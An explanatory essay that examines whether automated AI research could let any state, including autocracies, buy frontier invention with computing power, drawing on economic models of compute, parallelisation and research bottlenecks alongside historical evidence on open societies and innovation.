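# Whether automated AI research lets states buy invention with computing power

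## The argument that compute could buy invention

Compute, the AI industry's word for computing power, means either the specialised chips that AI systems run on or the number of calculations those chips perform. Some writers on AI and world politics now take seriously the idea that compute could buy invention. On this view, once AI systems can do research, a government with enough chips can get new technology much as it gets steel, by paying for the plant and running it.

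If compute could buy invention, that would challenge an old belief about political systems. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) describes the belief that authoritarian states could mobilise inputs and capital for early growth but could not cultivate the innovation that carries an economy past middle income. Innovation takes money and a skilled workforce, and autocrats tended to spend the money on their supporters while corrupt officials stole the funds for education and research. On this view, open societies would lead in technology because they had free inquiry, free criticism of authority and independent institutions.

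Spelled out, the argument against that view has four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI systems can do the work of human researchers.
2. The amount of that work a country can get grows with its compute.
3. Any state can build up compute, whatever its form of government.
4. The advantage of open societies in invention lay in the human work that AI now replaces.
5. So the advantage disappears.

Premises 1 and 2 together are meant to show that invention is compute-purchasable, meaning that more compute reliably yields more invention and no other scarce input limits it. This condition is demanding, because an AI system might do nine-tenths of a research project and leave a tenth that only a few people can do. Those people would then limit the pace, and extra chips would sit idle. In that case, Premise 4 would require open societies' advantage to lie in the nine-tenths that AI can do.

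*Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), by Moritz von Knebel of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, comes close to making the whole argument. It reviews scholars' explanations for the success of democracies and asks which would survive large-scale automation. In one short paragraph on innovation, von Knebel sees no good reason, on the face of it, to expect democracies to innovate better to the degree that AI systems come to drive the work. He says the same of weapons research, where competitive civilian markets used to give democracies an edge. This shifts the burden of proof more than it settles the question. Von Knebel cites AI results in protein folding, drug development and battery materials, but one can accept all of them and still think that the society around the machines matters. The paper also concedes that studies disagree about whether democracies were more inventive to begin with,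 and if they were not, they have little advantage to lose through automation.

### What a state would be buying

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds to any input. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of data and practice tasks through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. The result is a file of parameters, and running that file on new inputs is called inference.

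Copying the model's file costs almost nothing, but every running copy occupies chips. If one copy working continuously needs an amount of compute *c*, a state with inference compute *C* can run about *C*/*c* copies at once. Doubling *C* doubles the number of copies, and so does halving *c* by making the model more efficient. Human research institutions do not grow this way, because each new scientist takes twenty-odd years to educate.

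An AI agent is a model connected to tools and given a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after returning an answer, an agent can write a program, run it, read the error message, change the program and continue, sometimes for days. An agent that carries out research tasks is an automated researcher. *Technical primer*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026, describes agents at AI companies that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so premise 1 holds for part of the research process.

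The argument appeals to governments because automated researchers can be copied. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that they could work in parallel for as long as compute lasts, around the clock and much faster than people, though shortages of compute and the difficulty of fitting AI into an organisation's work could limit this. Governments have always been able to buy laboratories and instruments, but they recruit gifted researchers much less reliably, because such people are few, officials without the same gift struggle to identify them, and those they do find may prefer to work abroad. A government with one good model and enough chips could avoid this difficulty by running ten thousand copies of the model.

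However, a state also needs those chips for experiments. Research ideas need testing, and in AI the test is often a trial training run, which takes experimental compute. A chip cannot run an automated researcher and that researcher's experiment at the same time, so the state has to divide its chips among running researchers, testing their ideas and training new models.

### Inventing and catching up

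The comparison with steel is imperfect because states that bought steelworks in the twentieth century were catching up with technology that already existed, whereas frontier innovation means making something nobody has made before. The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that central bureaucracies are good at exploiting technology that is already accessible, while decentralised systems are good at pioneering new technology.

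Japan is a clear case. By 1980 its autoworkers were 17 percent more productive than American ones, and roughly two-thirds of Japanese research and development (R&D) went into improving processes rather than inventing products. Then the centre of computing moved from hardware to software. The close coordination between firms that had made Japanese factories efficient now crowded out new entrants, and American start-ups took the lead. Western Europe, similarly, grew fast by adopting American mass-production methods until the 1970s, when it had none left to adopt.

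The Soviet Union is the closer precedent, because there too people hoped that computers could replace a free institution. The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that computing could replace the market. Moscow built its counterpart to Silicon Valley at Zelenograd and directed it from the centre, but failed to get the same results from computers as the Americans. Frey, following Friedrich Hayek, argues that it failed because the planners' main problem was gathering local knowledge, which faster data processing did not solve.

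Frey expects decentralisation to be an advantage in AI as well, and rejects the idea that AI is a contest for a few "national champions" with the most compute and data. Part of that case is now dated, because it relied on large language models scoring about 5 percent on a test of reasoning, and AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The historical evidence is stronger, but it comes from states that gave computers to human planners and engineers. If premises 1 and 2 are right, it may not apply to machines that do the engineering themselves.

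Reproducing a known chip or drug with AI's help is therefore weak evidence for the argument, because closed states could already catch up and the argument depends on their being able to invent things first.

### AI that improves AI, and AI that invents other things

"Automated AI research" can mean AI systems improving AI, or AI systems doing science and engineering in general. Evidence that AI can do one does not necessarily show that it can do the other.

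AI companies have made the narrower goal explicit. OpenAI aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) in *When AI Builds AI*, their account of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They define AI R&D as scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, which excludes fields such as drug discovery. Within AI R&D, they separate the tasks of a research scientist (thinking up hypotheses, designing experiments, deciding how to allocate compute) from those of a research engineer (writing the code for an experiment, checking that it does not crash, fixing bugs). When the workshop met in July 2025, AI was adding the most value to the engineering tasks.

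Companies can automate this work by degrees. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) call the work "fully automated" only when AI systems run the entire process. AISI notes that people often call this recursive self-improvement. More capable AI does more research, the research produces more capable AI, and no human has to step in.

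A better training algorithm, though, is of little use in itself to a defence ministry that wants missiles or a health ministry that wants vaccines. AI research takes place almost entirely inside computers, where a program can often check a result within hours. Success there does not prove that the same systems can develop a drug, which researchers have to test on patients.

The narrow kind of automation still matters to the broad kind, because better models are better researchers. Toner and colleagues write that if AI systems ran all of AI R&D and no bottleneck persisted, their abilities could expand rapidly, perhaps into other sciences, manufacturing and military strategy. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American company that makes the Claude models, predicts shorter R&D cycles in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials. Better semiconductors would also provide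 more compute. These are forecasts, and they assume that skill transfers between fields. Fist and colleagues are less sure that it does, because gains on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, may not carry over to messy tasks with no clearly correct answer.

### Levelling, or a widening lead

People draw two different conclusions from these premises. One is that autocracies can now buy the inventive capacity they could not develop, so the form of government no longer matters to invention. Von Knebel's remarks on innovation point toward this conclusion.

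Ian Bremmer (2025), in *Can democracy survive AI?*, reaches a related conclusion by a different argument. Bremmer, who founded the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, expects the next wave of technology to favour closed, consolidated political systems. The claim builds on a J-shaped curve that Bremmer drew two decades ago to relate openness to stability. On this curve, mature democracies are stable because they are open, consolidated autocracies are stable because they are closed, and the countries in between are the least stable. The early internet favoured open systems, but Bremmer thinks AI favours closed ones because it gives power to whoever controls the data and the best models, and the Chinese Communist Party already has vast data, a surveillance apparatus and control of the economy. Bremmer does not argue that states can buy inventions, and a regime could become much harder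 to overthrow without becoming more inventive, so the claim does not directly support levelling.

The other conclusion is that the side with more compute, currently the United States, pulls ahead. Anthropic argues that more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and find more algorithmic improvements, which multiply what the compute can do. It argues that this feedback strengthens as models take over more of the research, turning a lead in compute into a lasting lead in AI. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and supports tighter controls on the chips they can buy, so it stands to benefit if people accept this argument.

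Avi Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), also published by Forethought, makes a more measured, quantitative version of the case. The United States has about nine times as much compute as China, but a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Because research parallelises imperfectly, that 3.5-fold advantage may make research only about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of the compute advantage. Parrack thinks this is still enough for the United States to slow its frontier research on safety grounds and keep its lead.

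From the Chinese side, the AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) worries about the same loop in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"). China's best models have trailed America's by about seven months on average. This lag can hold steady or shrink while the follower learns from the leader. But if stronger models speed up the building of their successors, the leader could start to advance faster than the follower, and the gap would grow. Qi adds that there is not yet enough evidence that this has happened.

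*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a much stronger belief that, once AI research is automated, any lead can only grow, so that even a small one becomes insurmountable. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *the free world must prevail* had already predicted billions of automated scientists and engineers, and complete dominance for whoever had them. RAND, the American research organisation, uses "decisive economic advantage" for the economic version, in which an early lead turns into lasting, self-reinforcing dominance. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines whether the leading country could achieve this through growth alone, without aggression.

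Whether the argument leads to levelling or a widening lead depends on premise 3. Levelling requires every state to be able to build up compute, while a widening lead requires some states to fail or to be much slower. China, under American export controls, is the obvious candidate. According to Anthropic, Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and Chinese laboratories are still short of chips. Both conclusions could also be partly right, since an autocracy with a fraction of the leader's compute might invent far more than it ever did before and still fall further behind.

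Neither conclusion attributes what the automated researchers produce to freedom. If the United States wins because it has more chips, then an autocracy with more chips would win by the same reasoning. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers are pursuing self-improving AI too. Anthropic does credit the chip lead to companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and other democracies, as well as to export policy. The open-society advantage would then come from having built the machines that now do the inventing, and it would last only until somebody else could build or buy machines as good.

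Critics have three main replies. Research taste, the judgement about which problems to pursue, which results to trust and when to give up an approach, may stay scarce however many copies of an AI are running. Experiments may stay expensive because they use a lot of compute or have to happen in the physical world. And a government that limits what AI may say or study may damage the research it is paying for.

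## What the edge of open societies in invention consists of

Premise 4 attributes the advantage of open societies to researchers' labour. The thinkers who argued for such an advantage mostly attributed it to arrangements between people, such as who may contradict whom and who decides what gets funded. Their accounts suggest five ways openness might produce invention, and an automated researcher would affect each differently.

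### Five channels

Free criticism exposes error. Karl Popper, who published *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in 1945, held that knowledge grows when some people propose ideas and others try to refute them, and that only democratic institutions can guarantee the freedom to do so. Soviet biology is the standard example of what can happen without that freedom. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, won Stalin's support, and in 1948 the state outlawed the subject. Many biologists knew that Lysenko was wrong but could not say so without losing their posts.

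Open societies also have many independent funders and firms, which make different bets. Friedrich Hayek argued that nobody knows in advance where useful knowledge will turn up, so a society does better when many people act on their own judgement than when one authority chooses for everyone. The economic historian Joel Mokyr applies a similar idea to early modern Europe, where a thinker persecuted by one ruler could often find a patron across the border. Mokyr shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics with Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who study how new firms displace old ones. Ozturk's *Creative Destruction or Destructive Consolidation* combines their work to argue that authoritarian populism undermines growth by eroding openness and pluralism.

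Findings circulate freely in open societies. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi compared scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. He argued that each chooses the next move by watching which pieces the others have fitted, and that no supervisor could assign the pieces as well. International scientific cooperation collapsed during the First World War. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on frontier research from abroad with those who had relied on research from home, and found that the collapse reduced both basic science and its use in new technology.

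Researchers can choose problems the government would rather they left alone. Polanyi defended this freedom against planners who wanted the state to direct science toward social needs. Academe Blog's *Academic Freedom May Lead to Economic Growth through Innovation* (2023) describes research linking greater academic freedom to more citations per patent, a common measure of patent quality.

Open countries can lose this freedom without banning anything. In early 2025 American news outlets published a list of words, including "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis", that federal agencies were flagging in research documents and grant applications. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) uses 28,081 economics working papers to compare American universities that depend heavily on federal research money with those that depend on it less. At the more dependent universities,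 the probability that a paper used a flagged word in the context of gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to the others. The drop also appeared in papers that did not acknowledge federal funding, which suggests self-censorship. About half of it came from papers mainly about those subjects. The effect is less certain for individual economists. When the researchers classified authors by their own university alone, it halved and was no longer statistically significant.

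The fifth channel is foreign talent. It has no single classic text, but Mokyr's fugitive thinkers are an early example, and the scientists who fled Nazi Germany are a famous one. An open country can damage its own advantage here too. Rohner and colleagues cite evidence that the China Initiative, an American programme that made joint research with China harder to fund and administer, set back Chinese scholars' careers and their collaborations with Americans.

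### Evidence that openness helps

Tang and Tang (2018), two scholars at Chinese universities, observe in *Democracy's Unique Advantage in Promoting Economic Growth* that every state needs obedience to keep order, but that obedience discourages people from trying new things. They argue that liberty is the best way to limit that damage and still keep order. An autocrat can copy a democracy's schools, laboratories and property law, but cannot safely copy its freedom to challenge institutions. They therefore expect liberty to matter little while a country is imitating others, and more as it approaches the frontier.

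Tang and Tang tested this on 79 developing countries between 1970 and 2010. They had no data on bottom-up innovation, so they used political stability as a proxy. They reasoned that people who can reform their institutions have less cause for unrest and more reason to invest. They estimated how much democracy adds to stability at each level of income, then how much stability adds to growth, and combined the two. At an income of $500 per person, the form of government made no difference. At $10,000, their estimates imply annual growth of 1.72 percent for a full democracy and 1.28 percent for a full autocracy.

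That result concerns stability and growth in a sample that excludes every country already developed in 1970, with no measure of frontier innovation. Economists usually use total factor productivity, the output that extra labour and capital do not explain, as a proxy for technical progress, and Tang and Tang found no sign that democracy raised it more in richer countries. They also regressed growth directly on democracy and income, and read the result as showing that democracy's effect does not depend on income. But in the coefficients they print, democracy's contribution shrinks as income rises and turns negative above roughly $1,500 a head.

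Cross-country comparisons at least use measures of innovation. *Political systems affect innovation* (Commander, De Silva and Estrin, 2022) plots the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy scores for 117 countries against their scores on the Global Innovation Index. More democratic countries scored higher. They also had more patent applications per million people, in a sample of 77 countries, and more business spending on R&D as a share of the economy, in a sample of 34.

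These are correlations. The plots of innovation scores and patents control for the size of each economy and leave out the poorest countries, but rich countries may still be both more democratic and more inventive for some other reason. The innovation index also includes the quality of political and legal institutions, which builds in part of the correlation. None of the measures isolates frontier innovation, since R&D spending is an input and a patent count gives a minor improvement the same weight as a breakthrough. There were also large exceptions. China and Vietnam scored well above what their political systems would predict, while India and Indonesia, both democracies, scored poorly.

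Following the same countries over time is a better test, because it can show whether a country becomes more inventive after it becomes more democratic. *Does democracy cause innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017) did this with worldwide data. It found that democracies produced more innovation than autocracies, but democratisation did not appear to be the cause on any of its measures of innovation. *The impacts of democracy on innovation* (Wang, Feng and colleagues) studied the same question using patent and trademark applications from 132 countries between 1980 and 2017, and von Knebel cites it as evidence that autocracies are less innovative. Trademarks measure frontier invention even less well than patents do, because a firm can register a new name for an old product.

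Only one of these projects, *Dictators, Democracies, and Discoveries*, measures discoveries directly. It uses a dataset of universities, scientists and major discoveries worldwide since 1900. Countries with high-quality political institutions produced more frontier research and more Nobel-winning discoveries, and sharp improvements or deteriorations in a country's institutions changed its output. Countries with better institutions also produced more frontier research for a given number of academics, so having more academics does not explain the whole advantage. Autocracies excelled in some fields but concentrated their research in fewer fields. This is the best evidence that open societies have an edge in invention, but it covers academic science, and a discovery is often decades away from a product.

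### Invention under autocratic rule

China is the obvious counterexample. Jennifer Lind, a professor of government at Dartmouth College, makes the case at length in the book *Autocracy 2.0*. Dartmouth's *Smart Authoritarianism* (2025) presents the book as an explanation of how China fostered innovation while keeping authoritarian control. Lind starts from what the political scientist Samuel Huntington called the king's dilemma, in which tight control holds back innovation but loosening it puts the ruler at risk of being overthrown. In the comment for Chatham House, Lind argues that China's leaders escaped the dilemma through "smart authoritarianism", a mix of firm political control and selective openness. They let students and scientists join research networks abroad, welcomed foreign investment, and tolerated private firms, private media and strong universities under party oversight.

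Lind's evidence is that China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index in 2025, that its firms lead or compete at the top in electric vehicles, batteries and drones, and that its laboratories have made world-leading advances in quantum communication. Some of China's record is frontier innovation, but other parts, such as high-speed rail, began as catching up. The index also has the same flaws here as in the comparison of democracies. Even so, the record is hard to reconcile with the claim that autocracies can only imitate. In *The Perfect Dictatorship?*, a review of Lind's book, Bequelin (2026) questions whether economic growth and draconian control are really compatible.

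The argument weakens the idea that only democracies can have the five channels more than it weakens the case for the channels themselves. By Lind's own account, China adopted some of them by giving its researchers access to foreign findings and allowing many firms to compete, but closed others by keeping criticism of the party off limits.

Facial recognition is a more precise test of what an autocratic state can do for invention. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms with records of government contracts, software registrations and local unrest. They classed a contract as politically motivated when a public security agency awarded it in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after its first such contract, a firm had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase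 of 48.6 percent. It produced more commercial software as well as more government software, and it was three times as likely to start exporting. Because unrest might be more common in booming places, the researchers repeated the analysis with unrest predicted from the weather, and the result held.

Police data explain part of such gains. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, compared police contracts in places with many surveillance cameras to those in places with few. The contracts that came with more video led firms to release about two additional commercial products over three years. The state was supplying footage that firms could not easily get elsewhere, and an algorithm trained on it can also recognise customers in a shop.

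These studies count software releases and major upgrades. In a footnote to *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that most of the products are micro-inventions, Mokyr's term for improvements within an existing technology, rather than macro-inventions, which open up a new one. The state also badly wanted facial recognition to work, and nothing a firm was likely to discover about it would have embarrassed the party. The same was true of the paper's historical parallels, Soviet aerospace and the chemical industry of imperial Germany. Commander and colleagues find a similar pattern in Russia, which has built hypersonic missiles but innovates much less in its broader economy. Autocracies seem to invent best when the ruler already knows which technology to ask for.

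### A million copies under one director

Suppose a state with plenty of compute runs a million copies of one capable model under a single research director who answers to the ruler. The copies read everything anyone publishes and do whatever research the director assigns. Which of the five channels has the state acquired?

A state that can run copies of an AI model that does research has much of what it would have wanted from foreign talent, although it still needs people who can build the model. Immigrant scientists also bring training and habits that differ from those of their hosts, which another copy of the same model does not.

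Results circulate almost perfectly inside the system, because the director can pass one copy's result to all the others within seconds. The state can also read what open societies publish without publishing anything in return. If those societies stopped publishing, however, the copies would lose access to foreign research, like the scientists whom the war cut off in 1914, and would have to rediscover what others already knew.

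Independent bets are harder to copy. Different researchers' judgements are useful together because their mistakes tend to differ, and copies of one model are likely to share many of theirs. A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. If the errors of any two researchers have a correlation of *r*, then averaging the judgements of *N* researchers is as good as averaging those of

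*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

researchers whose errors are unrelated. When *N* is very large, this comes to about 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent judges, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth two. A second million would add almost nothing. These values are only illustrations, and human scientists' errors are correlated too, since they attend the same universities and follow the same fashions.

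The director could order the copies to disagree. If chemists already have a list of fifty plausible catalysts, the copies can test all fifty, and their shared judgement hardly matters. A single model may also see what a whole field has missed. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026), an essay on AI-driven science, gives the example of an OpenAI model that disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture of Paul Erdős with tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply. Jeannot argues that AI systems lack the confirmation bias that makes entire research communities overlook promising directions, but also warns that automated science may narrow the range of approaches, much as factories reduced the variety of goods.

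But somebody also has to pay for an unusual idea. In a country with many funders, an approach that most experts consider hopeless can survive for years on one eccentric backer's money. The million copies share one budget, so an approach ends when the director gives up on it. That decision depends on the research taste of the director, or of the model. Having many funders protects against bad taste because no single person's mistake can close a line of work everywhere.

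Copies of an AI model can supply a great deal of criticism in the sense of finding mistakes. They can check proofs, rerun analyses and look for flaws in an experiment's design, and they have no career or family to protect. They may still miss errors they all make, and Jeannot warns that systematic errors can compound when automated pipelines use their own results as inputs.

Lysenko's critics, however, already knew what was wrong. They lacked a journal, an employer or a court that could protect them and act on what they said. A million copies of an AI researcher that report to one director give that person excellent advice, but they give nobody else any power. If a copy reports that the ruler's favourite theory is false, the director can ignore the report, shut down the copy or retrain the model until its copies stop producing such reports. The director may never have to do so if the state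 has already trained the model to avoid sensitive subjects.

Much the same applies to problems that a state would rather not study. A state that chooses research problems itself loses little if it wants better batteries, but it loses more when the useful question is whether its own vaccine is safe, what started an epidemic or whether a prestigious programme is failing. It also misses questions that no official would think to ask. The director could set aside compute for the copies to pursue whatever they judged important, but a ruler who allowed that and let the results out would be relaxing political control, a decision that more chips would not make easier.

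### What labour cannot replace

Von Knebel has a reply to much of this. He argues that democracies spread because they had an "evolutionary advantage" over their rivals, which came partly from handling information and making decisions better. He thinks automation is more likely to remove this source of the advantage than any other. AI could let a central government process quantities of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners, and machine learning benefits from having all the data in one place, so centralisation might become a strength instead of a handicap. This argument goes further than premise 4 requires, since it implies that AI can replace some of the institutions as well as the researchers.

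The argument is persuasive when the information exists and somebody has to combine it. A central system could probably allocate telescope time or spot duplicated experiments better than a committee. The argument is much weaker if the information never reaches the centre, which was Frey's objection to Soviet planning. Fear gives people a further reason to hide information. Faster processing does not give anyone an alternative source of funding or the right to contradict the ruler. Both depend on institutions, which neither human nor machine labour replaces.

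Premise 4 is therefore partly right. If open societies led because they trained and attracted more scientists, automated researchers could erase the lead. But *Dictators, Democracies, and Discoveries* finds that good institutions went with more frontier research per academic as well as more academics, which suggests that the lead didn't come from numbers alone. Some of the difference per academic may still come from the quality of the people, which copies of a strong model could match. No one has measured how much each factor contributed to the historical advantage, so we can't yet say how much of it AI would remove.

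The state in the thought experiment could also license ten companies with ten different models, give each its own budget and let them criticise one another's results. This would extend Lind's bounded pluralism to machines and restore many of the independent bets and most technical criticism in any field where the ruler had no stake in the answer. The remaining disadvantages would be the ruler's political interest in some subjects and the risk that the ruler might interfere at any time.

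Open societies could lose some of their channels through automation. An American company that runs a million copies under one head of research is organised internally much like the state in the thought experiment, but rivals, universities and journals outside it can try what it rejected and publish its mistakes. Jeannot points out that a few organisations own the infrastructure for AI-driven science, and that the Genesis Mission, the American government's plan to double scientific productivity within ten years, takes its priorities from national security and industrial competition. If most research moved into three or four such organisations, an open society might make fewer independent bets than an autocracy that had licensed ten of them.

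## How compute turns into research work

### What it would mean to buy invention

Under premise 2, a country with more compute gets more research. The argument also depends on how much more, and on whether the gain ever runs out. Economists measure this with an elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If a state adds one percent to its compute without hiring anyone, building laboratories or changing its laws, and its rate of invention rises by half a percent, the elasticity is 0.5.

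A state can buy invention with compute, in the exact sense, if that elasticity stays clearly above zero no matter how much compute the state adds. If the elasticity falls toward zero, invention approaches a ceiling and something other than compute has become scarce.

With an elasticity below one, a rich enough state could still buy more invention, but it would have to more than double its compute each time it wanted to double its rate of invention. At an elasticity of 0.5, the first doubling takes four times the original compute, and the second takes sixteen times. Steel production is easier to scale, since a second identical mill doubles output.

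AI can make invention cheaper without letting more computing power produce more of it. A drug company that replaces half its chemists with AI saves money on salaries. But if a shortage of trial patients limits how fast the company can develop drugs, it brings out no more drugs than before, and extra chips would not help.

Compute can also help research enormously and then stop helping. Benjamin Jones (2025) gives an example from economics in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. A computer takes a minute to do the matrix algebra for one large statistical regression, which would take a lifetime by hand. Economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much, because calculation was only one of the things holding it back.

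### From chips to copies

The simplest model of automated research starts with the number of copies of the AI that can run at once, *N*, which is inference compute *C* divided by *c*, the compute each copy uses. Without new chips, the growth of *N* depends on how fast engineers lower *c*. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to run a language model at a given level of performance halves about every six months. At that rate, the same chips would run sixteen times as many copies after two years. The six-month figure is midway between an estimate that training efficiency doubles about every eight months and an estimate that the cost of running models halves about every four months, which partly reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins.

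Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools several estimates and finds a slower pace, equivalent to a halving about every nine months. These estimates differ by a factor of ten, so forecasts of how many automated researchers a given stock of chips will support deserve little trust beyond a year or two. Forethought still expects that soon after AI can do all of AI R&D, automated researchers will outnumber today's leading human researchers by orders of magnitude.

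A more basic weakness of counting copies is that it treats quality as a kind of quantity. Tadepalli illustrates this with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If researchers differ only in how much they produce, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to a state that runs a million copies of a mediocre model. Counting copies is most reliable for comparing states that run equally capable models.

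### The parallelisation penalty

Twice as many researchers working at once do less than twice the work. Two of them may pursue the same idea without knowing it, or one may need a result that the other has not finished. A common way to represent this parallelisation penalty is to let research speed grow as

*N*^*λ*, with *λ* between 0 and 1.

If *λ* is 0.5, running four times as many copies doubles the speed of research, and running a hundred times as many makes it ten times as fast.

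Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast gives a rough idea of the exponent:

3.5^*λ* = 1.9, so *λ* = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51.

Nine times the compute would then give 9^0.51, or about three times the speed. This illustration extends Parrack's two figures, and Parrack offers the 1.9 only as roughly right. It covers compute as a whole, since a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments as well as more automated researchers. A country with nine times the compute gets this speedup only if its laboratories work as one, because laboratories that compete in secret duplicate more of each other's research.

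The penalty matters less outside research. Parrack points out that a ninefold edge in compute would let the United States run about nine times as many AI workers across its economy and armed forces. Two agents that process different insurance claims do not interfere with each other. A compute advantage therefore increases routine output almost proportionally, but speeds up discovery much less.

The discount helps whoever has less compute. Suppose a society's institutions make its research twice as fast as a rival's would be with the same chips. To match it, the rival would need *k* times as much compute, where *k*^0.51 = 2, so *k* is about 3.9. This is again an illustration, and it is sensitive to the exponent *λ*. If *λ* were 0.3, the rival would need about ten times as much compute, and if *λ* were 0.8, it would need less than two and a half times as much.

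The result also depends on how good institutions help research. The near-fourfold figure assumes that they double the speed of the whole research effort, for instance by ending hopeless projects early. If they only make each researcher do the work of two, the effect is the same as having twice as many copies, and the rival needs only twice the compute to catch up.

Institutions might instead reduce the duplication itself, as they do in Polanyi's account of science. If openness raised *λ* from 0.5 to 0.6, 10,000 copies would work about 250 times as fast as a single copy, up from 100 times. The advantage would grow with the number of copies, so open societies would gain more from automation than closed ones. But a single research director who can see what every copy is doing might reduce duplication just as well. Nobody has measured any of these effects for automated researchers.

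### Ideas that get harder to find

Researchers can make each discovery only once, and they tend to make the easy ones first. Tadepalli's examples from AI are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. Both brought large gains.

Growth economists represent this by dividing research speed by a power of the technology already reached. If *A* is the level of technology and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, then

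growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *N*^*λ* / *A*^*β*,

where *δ* is a constant. Take *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 1. Every time technology doubles, the same number of copies produces half the growth, and restoring the old rate takes four times as many copies.

Under this equation, a permanent advantage in compute gives a state a permanent lead in technology, but the lead does not keep growing. Suppose that one of two rival states always has nine times as much compute as the other, and that neither copies the other. The state with more compute moves ahead at first, but it also reaches the hard ideas sooner, which slows it down. In the long run, its technology settles at a fixed multiple of its rival's, 9^(*λ*/*β*). With *λ* at 0.51, this is about threefold if *β* is 1 and about 1.75-fold if *β* is 2.

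It can keep growing if the technology is AI, because better AI lowers *c* and lets the same chips run more copies. Progress speeds up if this feedback outruns the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Forethought concluded in 2025 that it probably would. Tadepalli more recently estimated that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of two needed to keep the process going. That margin is too small to mean much, because the 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research, and the threshold is one.

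Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is below the threshold. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if a one-point rise made AI R&D at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9 percent, though they think the figure has been rising. Both calculations hold compute fixed, so they do not show how much a state gains by adding chips. That depends on the elasticity of research with respect to inference compute, which is the most important number for premise 2. Outsiders cannot yet estimate it, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of AI companies' R&D spending goes to running automated researchers.

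### Weak links

All of this treats research as a single kind of work, but people may still have to do some of the tasks in a project. Suppose AI can do the tasks that take up half of a project's time, and only people can do the rest. If AI does its half instantly, the project finishes in half the time, and adding more chips cannot shorten it further.

Jones builds a model of research around this idea, in which machines do some tasks and people do others. One parameter controls how much a slow task holds back overall progress. Jones mostly uses the value at which progress behaves like a harmonic mean, an average dominated by low values. If two equally important tasks start at speed 1 and one becomes infinitely fast, the harmonic mean rises only to 2. The harmonic mean corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of one half, and when the elasticity is below one, the scarcer input holds back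 output.

Jones then asks how much faster research could go per dollar spent if AI became infinitely good at certain tasks. The calculation assumes that machines and other non-labour inputs account for a third of research spending, roughly their share in the United States and other rich countries.

| Tasks at which machines become infinitely productive | Greatest possible acceleration |
|---|---|
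| Half of the tasks machines already do | 1.44 times |
| All the tasks machines already do | 2.25 times |
| All of those, and a quarter of the tasks people do now | 4 times |
| All of those, and nine-tenths of the tasks people do now | 225 times |

In this model, how many research tasks AI can do matters much more than how well it does them. To make research ten times as fast, AI has to take over about half of the tasks that people do now. If it takes over fewer, research can't reach that speed, however productive AI is at the tasks it does. Once AI does 80 percent of them, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as before.

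Automation alone is not enough to speed up research either. A state could fully automate its research and get little more invention than before if the machines were barely cheaper than the people they replaced.

The result depends heavily on how much slow tasks hold back the rest. Jones cites research covering hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found bottlenecks in every one and put the median field close to the harmonic mean. But that research looked at differences between the people in a team, and machines might combine differently. For example, a chemist with a poor sense of which compounds will work could make up for it if AI can test all of them, so the human judgement that looked like a bottleneck would be replaceable. Jones also expects AI to be able to speed up mathematics and software design far more than drug development or particle physics.

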